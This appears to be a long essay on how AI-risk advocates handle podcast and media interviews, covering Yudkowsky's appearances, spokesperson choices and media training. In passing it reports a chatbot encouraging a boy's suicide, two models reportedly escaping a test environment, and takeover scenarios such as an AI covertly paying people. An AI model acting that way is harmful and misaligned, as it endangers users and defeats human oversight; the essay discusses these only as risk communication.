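He gave one concrete example, a boy whose chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself, to show that AI can behave in ways nobody programmed. A listener observed that most people telling this story would at least have mentioned that the boy did kill himself. Leaving that out probably made the speaker seem cold as well as abstract.

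Other listeners were pleased. One who was partway through the interview was impressed and thought media preparation had helped, and another agreed that he had improved on earlier interviews. A third liked how he asks interviewers to play a rogue AI and work out what they would do. He could have improved and still been hard to follow. Most of the LessWrong users, though, were guessing how strangers would react.

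### Host, guest or length

| Yudkowsky's interview | Length | Host | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bankless* | 1 h 38 min | Unprepared, no settled view | Claims went untested |
| Ross Scott | 2 h 43 min | Unprepared, sceptical | They meant different things by intelligence |
| Ezra Klein | 1 h 9 min | Prepared, fairly sympathetic | The guest didn't answer the main objection |

The guest is the most likely explanation for why some of these interviews were clearer than others. Klein was the most knowledgeable host, and Scott's interview was more than twice as long as Klein's, but neither interview seems to have been the clearest. Yudkowsky can explain his own argument well, but he seems to struggle when somebody brings a different one. Adams and Hoffman mostly let him explain. Scott and Klein each had a view of their own, and both times listeners felt that Yudkowsky gave analogies instead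 of an answer.

Comments on other interviews fit this pattern. One of Scott's viewers remembered Yudkowsky going in circles with Lex Fridman, a podcaster who has worked in AI research. A listener who mostly agrees with Yudkowsky called his conversation with the economist Russ Roberts a "train wreck", even though Roberts had opened with an easy question. But people seldom write about interviews that went normally, so the bad ones are easier to find.

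Interview length probably still matters somewhat. A listener to the Klein episode thought Yudkowsky did best in long interviews, where he has time to discover what the host is missing and find an analogy that fits, but he had little time for that with Klein. A fairer comparison would have Klein interview Soares for the same 69 minutes, or Yudkowsky for three hours. Until then, an advocate who has had trouble with objections shouldn't assume that a better-informed host will solve the problem.

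### One answer rewritten

On Bankless, Adams asked why it was hard to give an AI a basic sense of morality. Yudkowsky said it would be hard even to get one to copy a strawberry, cell by cell, without destroying the world. He then made the comparison with evolution that Pope later attacked.

Hoffman tried to sum this up by saying that his brain was an accidental by-product of the drive to reproduce, and he asked what the parallel was with AI. This was the right question, because it asked for the missing step. Yudkowsky first responded to the summary, saying that every organ in the body is a reproductive organ and that this was conventional science. He then turned to AI, asking what new law would make it want exactly what its builders had optimised it for.

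That last question does contain the answer. But listeners had to turn it into a statement themselves, know what "optimise" means here and realise that the builders correspond to evolution. Hoffman also seems to have thought the example was about where brains come from, when its point was that evolution didn't get what it selected for. Yudkowsky didn't correct him. A clearer answer would be:

> A company training an AI can't write down what the AI should want, so it repeatedly rewards behaviour it likes. The AI ends up with whatever goals happened to produce that behaviour. Evolution similarly favoured ancestors who had more children, but we ended up enjoying sex for its own sake and used condoms once we had them. I expect the same with AI. Its goals will look like ours during training, but they'll diverge from ours once it's powerful enough to do things it could never do in training. If it's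 much smarter than all of us, it will get what it wants, and we'll die.

This takes less than a minute to say and doesn't soften the conclusion. It leaves out the strawberry, which requires listeners to imagine a technology nobody has before they can see why the task is hard. It also makes the argument easier to attack, because even an unprepared host can now ask whether evolution really did something similar. The guest could raise this without being asked:

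> Some researchers think that's a bad comparison, because evolution could only shape how we learn, whereas training changes the AI's thinking directly. I agree that's a real difference, but it doesn't reassure me much, because we still can't check which goals training has produced.

### Advice on answering, and disputes about it

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, has given interviews to Czech newspapers, radio, television and popular podcasts. He tries to explain rather than persuade, often by giving listeners a smaller, more familiar version of the problem. When an interviewer asked why people couldn't just switch off a dangerous system, he pointed out that nobody could shut down the New York Stock Exchange in practice, because enough people would always defend it. An AI that many people depended on could become just as hard to remove.

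Explaining works better than persuading with an unprepared host, who can't protect the audience from a sales pitch. A guest who is explaining can also admit a weak point without feeling that they have lost. But guests who want a halt to AI development should still say so, because if they only explain how neural networks work, listeners will have to guess why they came.

Advocates disagree about how bluntly to begin. Jeffrey Ladish, the former Anthropic engineer who appeared with Bernie Sanders, favours saying at the start that we might all die. Kulveit would rather talk about losing control over the future than tell people that their children will die. He thinks people in pain and terror don't see the problem clearly, and that a movement built around doom rewards whoever believes in it most. A reader of his advice doubted that these harms came close to outweighing the benefit of many more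 people taking the danger seriously.

A LessWrong user's conversation with their father shows what can happen without the plain statement. The user first explained the theory of AI systems whose goals don't match ours. The father took this to be the more familiar danger of giving powerful tools to people with different values, which he considered risky but hardly a threat to human existence. The user then explained that the AI itself could be the problem even if nobody meant any harm, and compared it to builders who destroy an anthill because it is in the way of a road. This explanation worked much better. An unprepared host may misunderstand in the same way and never find out, so it is worth asking the host to restate the argument in their own words.

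Some of the disagreement about how guests should open comes from disagreement about what will happen. Kulveit expects people to lose control gradually and thinks a takeover by a single system is unlikely, so "losing control" describes his view accurately. The same phrase would be evasive if Yudkowsky used it. Guests should therefore open with the outcome they expect, and explain what "losing control" means if they use the phrase. Kulveit's interviews have mostly gone well, but he turns down most requests, and mistakes made in Czech don't spread widely.

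Kulveit also avoids describing a single scenario in detail, because listeners will think of a way to prevent that one and feel safe. But a commenter on *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, after hearing Bengio and Tegmark, complained that advocates never explain step by step how the catastrophe happens, and summed up their case as "exponential curve, panic panic, [waves hands] boom!" A guest can satisfy both by telling one story, then pointing out which parts of it would be true of many others. For example, the microscopic machines in Yudkowsky's story are replaceable, but it matters that an AI could pay people to do things for it without their knowing why.

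Most of the advice on examples favours concrete cases before theory. Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution persuaded one listener to the Klein interview, but only because evolution had long been central to how that listener saw the world. The listener thought the comparison was too far from what most people already understand. The two OpenAI models that reportedly escaped a test environment in 2026 are an easier starting point. People will want to know how that could happen, and the guest can answer with the theory. The guest shouldn't claim too much, though, because an AI can escape a test without wishing to harm anyone.

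Real cases also help address a common criticism of Soares and Yudkowsky's book. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that it relies on vague theory illustrated with long parables and analogies, where readers would expect evidence. They have a stake in the matter, since their critics say their work will destroy the world. But a friendlier reviewer, who thought the book was better argued than some of Yudkowsky's earlier work, made much the same complaint. An analogy can make a claim easier to understand, as the anthill did, but it gives people little reason to believe the claim.

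Unprepared hosts often ask several questions at once, as Adams did. The guest should pick the hardest one, say which it is and offer to come back to the others, even though it is tempting to answer the easiest. If Yudkowsky had done this, *Bankless* listeners would have heard at least one argument against his position.

### Whether friendly ignorance misinforms the audience

Sceptics think a friendly host who doesn't know the subject does the audience a disservice. Bender and Hanna found a good example in the panel that Sanders hosted in 2026. Tegmark told viewers to go to the zoo in Washington and see whether the smartest species was in the cages. Sanders replied that this meant we had a lot to worry about. Hanna objected that being more intelligent doesn't by itself make one species dominate another, and Bender said that viruses and bacteria can kill us too. They also complained that Sanders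 cited scientists who fear AI and ignored those who think the fear is nonsense.

They are right about the zoo, since Sanders treated Tegmark's comparison as settling the matter. Tegmark could have raised the objection himself by saying, "Being clever doesn't make an animal want to lock others up. I worry that we're building something cleverer than us and can't choose what it wants." That would have given viewers a better argument and shown them where to disagree.

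An advocate who raises the strongest objection to their own argument therefore answers part of the complaint. This works best when the objection concerns a single doubtful step, such as Tegmark's inference from intelligence to domination or Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution. It takes some time and may raise a doubt that some listeners hadn't had. No experiment seems to have tested whether it makes AI safety advocates more or less persuasive.

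It doesn't deal with the rest, because the guest still chooses the objection and has the last word on it. Bender and Hanna also reject the panel's whole description of AI. When David Krueger, another panellist, said the danger came from autonomous agents, not chatbots, Bender described agents as text generators that somebody has connected to other software. Their guest, Nathalie Maréchal, said the panel blamed AI for decisions that people make. Someone who expects superintelligence is unlikely to do justice to that view. They would probably answer, as Yudkowsky could have answered Scott, that what a system is made of doesn't settle what it can do, and move on.

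An informed critic would present the opposing view better. Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Arvind Narayanan, a much more sceptical computer scientist at Princeton. The hosts wanted them to look for common ground, so neither had to win. If a host has room for only one guest, the advocate can suggest a critic for a later episode, as Yudkowsky did when Adams asked him. The advocate can also ask a critic to write the objection in two sentences before the interview, and then read it out word for word.

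## Choosing and training the speaker

Shows usually invite a particular person, who may not be the best speaker. If that person proposes a colleague instead, the host may lose interest. If the host would accept the colleague 60% of the time, the colleague would have to win over about 1.7 times as many listeners as the invitee (1 ÷ 0.6) to justify the swap. It is safer to accept first and then ask the producer whether someone else might suit the audience better.

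### Who could go

The best-known figure is the easiest to book and has heard most of the objections before. But opponents have had years to collect material about that person, as the complaints about Eliezer Yudkowsky's dress and manner show. A trained spokesperson has a shorter public record and more time to practise. Listeners know that a spokesperson's job is to persuade them, though, and a curious host can soon ask questions that a non-specialist can't answer.

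A scientist such as Yoshua Bengio can answer technical questions and is hard to dismiss as a crank. But research doesn't prepare anyone to argue on stage, and Bengio's side lost the Munk Debate. Scientific credentials are also less persuasive when the other side has them too, as Yann LeCun did in that debate.

A former employee of an AI company, such as Jacob Coxon, can describe what people there say in private. Nine days after he resigned from Anthropic, the headline of Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026) called him "the Face of AI Safety". Working at a leading company doesn't guarantee such attention. Jan Leike was more senior when he left OpenAI, but his resignation post drew far fewer views. It probably helped Coxon that colleagues confirmed what he said. Lichtenberg reports that two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed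 his account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Even listeners who can't judge an argument about superintelligence can notice when people who could lose their jobs agree with it.

Critics will look into what a former employee believed before taking the job. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic, and that an organised group helped stage his exit. Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build human-level AI, grants that the fear seems heartfelt. If Goertzel is right about the earlier beliefs, they don't discredit what Coxon saw at the companies, but they do make the story of a programmer frightened by his own work misleading. A former employee can avoid misleading listeners by saying in the first few minutes what they believed before they were hired.

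The last option is a creator the audience already trusts. Chmel and colleagues' experiment suggests that people who seldom discuss politics can be persuasive when they do. A creator may also reach people who would never choose an episode about AI. The drawback is that a creator can check every line of a video with an expert beforehand, but can't check an answer to a host's unexpected question.

### What experiments on credibility add

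In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. They attributed an article about whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, net persuasion immediately after reading was about 23 percentage points for trusted sources and 7 for distrusted ones.

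Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Readers of the trusted sources had partly drifted back, while readers of the distrusted ones had moved towards the articles' claims, apparently because they remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. In a study two years later, Hovland and Herbert Kelman found that reminding people of the speaker restored the difference. So a guest's credentials may matter less a month after a single interview than on the day, though they matter for longer if the guest keeps appearing in clips.

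Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman showed in 1981 that credentials also matter more to people who think a subject doesn't affect them. The students in their study heard an argument for a compulsory final exam. Those who thought the exam would start in ten years paid more attention to the speaker's expertise, while those who expected to take it themselves paid more attention to the quality of the arguments. By analogy, a professor may be the better choice for an audience that thinks dangerous AI is remote, and the person who argues most clearly may be better for an audience that is already worried.

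A 1966 experiment helps explain the appeal of people who leave AI companies. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but was about as persuasive as a prosecutor when he argued for tougher ones, against his own interest. Coxon also acted against his financial interest when he left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him his equity.

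The participants in these experiments were students, and the topics were much less strange than extinction, so the results can't show how much a credential helps a speaker on a podcast. But they suggest that a host's introduction should mention anything the speaker gave up, not just where they worked.

Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety may be "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. A former employee who still has friends or shares at a company should expect a host to ask about those ties.

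### The Center for AI Safety's two appointments

In May 2025 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the one-sentence statement on extinction that Hank Green read out, hired John Sherman as a national spokesperson. Sherman was a Peabody Award-winning television journalist who had started a podcast about extinction from AI in late 2023, after reading about the danger alarmed him. The podcast gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months, according to the center's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. His job was to give interviews and launch a network of podcasts that would use humour and "parental instinct" to reach people outside universities and government.

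Soon afterwards an old podcast remark of his resurfaced, and the center dropped him. He had said that members of the public would attack AI labs if they understood the danger.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one user called the dismissal a surrender to a pressure campaign and said it made the campaigners seem to have a point. Others thought the remark was reasonable in context, since Sherman had talked for hours and somebody had cut the worst moments together. They also noted that the remark fell far short of incitement, which in American law requires something close to a call for imminent lawbreaking.

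A critic of the remark replied that the legal test was the wrong one to use, because unstable listeners may hear a prediction of violence as encouragement. This concern is stronger for a national spokesperson than for an independent podcaster. Someone else suggested that people should be free to say such things, but at a group that doesn't need political allies.

The most damaging complaint was that the center shouldn't have hired Sherman if it was going to dismiss him over a remark like that. His episodes were public, and anyone can search an automatic transcript for words such as "burn" and "attack". The center also knew how he talked, since its announcement quoted him describing extinction as "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". It seems to have wanted someone blunt without deciding how blunt he could be.

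Sherman kept working as an advocate after the center dismissed him. He still hosts the AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*, which is still only about extinction. In *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*, he raises money for GuardRailNow, the Baltimore nonprofit behind the network. Dismissing him protected the center's reputation, but a hostile host can still play the old clip to any other advocate.

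The center's next choice was very different. Center for AI Safety (2026) announced Rochelle Nadhiri as its head of public engagement in June. She had run communications at Robinhood, a share-trading app, and managed a $50 million research fund at Meta. Her duties cover media relations and "narrative strategy", though the announcement doesn't call her a spokesperson. It doesn't mention extinction, and Nadhiri describes AI safety as "a concrete challenge impacting real institutions".

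A communications executive is much less likely to lose her job over something she says. She is also less likely to hold the attention of people who have never thought about AI, which Sherman was supposed to do. That weakness matters less if Nadhiri mostly picks and prepares other speakers, and the center can send a scientist to one show and a parent to another.

### MIRI's communications team

MIRI built its communications team after it moved away from technical research. One hire had spent 19 years teaching high-school English and keeping teenagers interested. About six months into the job, he wrote that the team was publishing less than it wanted to because its standards were so high. Its members try to say only what they believe. They also worry that lively writing will make readers suspect a sales pitch, so he found it hard to write in his own voice. MIRI planned to let its staff write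 more personally in 2025, so that one person would be responsible for each mistake.

A reader urged MIRI to stop leading with its near-certainty of doom and tell the public that experts disagree, which the reader thought would be frightening enough. A MIRI employee replied that "we're really not sure" is a bad thing to say if you are sure. Both have a point, and sending different speakers addresses both concerns. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% can honestly say so to a general audience. If Yudkowsky were trained to say it, he wouldn't believe his own message, and a good interviewer would probably notice.

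There seems to be no detailed public account of how MIRI prepared Yudkowsky and Nate Soares for their 2025 book tour. An employee has said only that the book and its publicity were unlike anything the organisation had tried. *MIRI Task 01042026* (Mazraei, 2026) gives an outsider's view of the results. Mazraei wrote it as a trial task when applying for a communications job at MIRI, so it isn't MIRI policy. It recommends Yudkowsky for addressing committed supporters and getting attention, Soares for giving accessible explanations, and the chief executive, Malo Bourgon, for addressing institutions.

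Mazraei also cites a document that describes Soares's explanations of doom in mainstream appearances as "over-polished and too compressed". After watching one of his television interviews, she was disappointed that he had hardly described how extinction would happen. A speaker can rehearse a short answer until it no longer includes the reasons, though people more often complain that advocates are unpolished. A two-sentence answer that works on television is too short for an hour-long podcast, so a guest needs a long version too.

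### Programmes for creators

MIRI and the Center for AI Safety mostly help people who know about AI talk to the public. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley instead teaches experienced creators about AI. It lasts eight weeks, and at least 60% of what the fellows publish in that time must be about AI's effects on society, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Fellows could meet that requirement by covering only jobs, without ever mentioning extinction.

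Its first dozen or so fellows included former climate campaigners and a creator from BookTok, TikTok's book community. Most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. At the closing event, Jeffrey Ladish warned them against using terms such as "mesa-optimizers", which are AI systems that have developed goals of their own during training. "No one will understand you," he said. He had worked out his own explanation of the danger by talking to strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. This costs almost no money and is good practice for a podcast, because a bored stranger will change the subject when a colleague would nod politely.

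The Future of Life Institute runs its media accelerator as a grant programme instead of a course. Its planned budget of $100,000 a month, split equally among its 30 projects, would give each $40,000 over a year, though the actual grants surely vary a lot.

Some of the videos these groups support explain how researchers measure progress in AI or show existing systems behaving oddly, and leave out the most frightening forecasts. This lets creators say what they believe, but a donor paying for warnings about extinction may get fewer than expected. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether the fellows' audiences changed their minds, or whether the fellows kept covering AI once the 60% rule no longer applied.

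### What media training consists of

A journalist who covers AI, and whose sources often ask for media advice, says there is very little to learn and that most of it is picking up the phone. A podcaster's guide for other guests also requires little time, and is meant for people with a few hours to prepare, or only one. The following routine is based on those two guides and on problems in earlier interviews.

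The guest starts by listening to the show, ideally an episode with another outsider. The guest should find out who listens, what the host hopes to get from the conversation and whether anyone will edit it. On an edited show, a guest who garbles an answer can stop and give it again. The producer may not have a list of questions yet but can usually name the topics. The guest can also ask when the episode will come out.

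Many listeners decide in the first few minutes whether to keep listening, so the guest's first answer should take less than a minute and get to the subject, leaving out where they went to university. The guest should also be able to state the whole message in under 100 words, or about 40 seconds, because most people are only half listening and this may be all they remember.

The guest chooses about three points to make, with a simple example for each, and decides what not to discuss. Notes should fit on a sticky note, because people who read out full sentences sound wooden.

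After that the guest practises aloud, first alone and then in two mock interviews. In one, a friend plays a hostile host who interrupts, repeats a question a few minutes later, and builds false assumptions into questions. For example, the friend can ask, "Why did MIRI give up on technical research?" MIRI only said that research was no longer its top priority, so the guest has to correct the question before answering it. The friend can also ask why anyone should trust Yudkowsky, who once doubted that neural networks, the basis of today's AI, would get far. He has admitted he was wrong, so the guest should acknowledge the mistake, then explain why MIRI thinks the danger doesn't depend on how people build the system.

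In the other mock interview, somebody from outside the field plays a friendly host who knows nothing about AI. The host should ask what ordinary words such as "model" mean, misunderstand at least one answer and accept a weak one without complaint. At the end, the host explains the argument back in their own words, and the guest needs a new explanation if the host describes evil robots.

Finally, the guest watches the recordings. The podcaster's guide suggests counting every "um" and trying again if there is more than one a minute. Listing unexplained terms and unanswered questions is probably more useful. A friend will also give better feedback if the guest asks about one thing, such as speaking speed, instead of just asking how it went.

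Remote guests should test the sound as well. The podcaster gets the best results in a walk-in wardrobe, where the clothes absorb the echo. A phone in the same room can record a backup.

### Whether training teaches evasion

The journalist's guide describes a technique that politicians use on television. The speaker acknowledges the question, uses a linking phrase to move to a prepared message, and then expands on it. The journalist thinks the technique suits short live interviews but is too uncooperative for most others.

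This technique is worrying because audiences often don't notice it. In experiments that Todd Rogers and Michael Norton published in 2011, many listeners failed to notice when a speaker answered a different but similar question. They also preferred a speaker who answered the wrong question fluently to one who answered the right question badly. Listeners noticed more often when the question stayed on the screen during the answer.

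Dodging a question is risky on a podcast, because the host has time to ask it again and anyone who publishes a clip can print the question across the top. Dodging also looks especially bad when advocates do it, because they accuse AI companies of hiding what they know. A guest can still move to a prepared point after giving a direct answer in one sentence. If the guest doesn't want to answer, "I'm not going to discuss that" is more honest than changing the subject, and it works better because a vague reply invites the host to try again.

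### Whether training works

No study seems to have measured whether media training improves interviews about AI risk. The nearest evidence is a controlled experiment on a semester-long science communication course, published by Margaret Rubega and colleagues in 2021. Audiences scored trainees and similar people who didn't take the course, both before and after it. The trainees improved very slightly, and no more than the others.

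The scores also varied so much that the audiences hardly seemed to agree on what good communication was. Those trainees were learning to explain science in general, so the result may not apply to someone rehearsing one argument for one show. But if a whole semester does so little, an organisation shouldn't assume that an afternoon with a consultant will make a poor speaker good, and choosing someone else may help more.

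An organisation could test quite cheaply whether its training works. It would film several speakers answering the same ten objections, train a random half of the speakers, and film everyone again a month later. Strangers who didn't know which recordings came after the training would each watch one, write down the argument they had heard and say whether they believed it. The untrained half is needed for comparison because people get better at answering a question simply by answering it again.

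### Disclosing payment

ControlAI paid for some of the most-watched videos about AI risk, and paying creators raises a problem that sending a guest doesn't. Viewers trust a creator partly because they think the creator chose the subject. If they later learn that the creator was paid, they may doubt the argument too. Hank Green showed that he saw the distinction when he replied to The Philadelphia Inquirer by pointing to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with both critics of AI hype and people who fear AI.

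The US Federal Trade Commission tells people who are paid to endorse a product to disclose the payment clearly. This guidance was written for products, and it is less clear how far it covers a nonprofit that pays for a video about extinction. YouTube also requires creators to mark videos that contain paid promotion. Neither policy fits a fellowship very well, because a fellow may get general support instead of payment for a particular video.

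An advocacy group should ask for payments to be disclosed even where no rule requires it. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that a programme for Democratic-leaning creators had offered them up to $8,000 a month under contracts that limited what they could say about the arrangement. The organisers disputed the account, but the coverage focused on the secrecy. Critics already suspect AI safety groups of similar arrangements, as the reports about Coxon's publicity firm show, so a hidden payment would confirm their suspicions.

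In 2020, Martin Eisend and colleagues pooled experiments on sponsored content and found that disclosure helped people recognise advertising and somewhat lowered their opinion of the brand and the source. A group that discloses its payments to a creator should therefore expect to persuade slightly fewer people per view. But losing a creator whose audience feels deceived would be much worse, and viewers have a right to take the payment into account.

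The creator should name the group near the start of the video, say what it campaigns for, and say whether it chose the topic or approved the script, because a label such as "sponsored" gives viewers little information. The contract should let the creator disagree with the group on air. If a podcast later invites the creator to talk about AI, the creator should tell the host about the payment before recording, because the label on the original video won't appear on the podcast.
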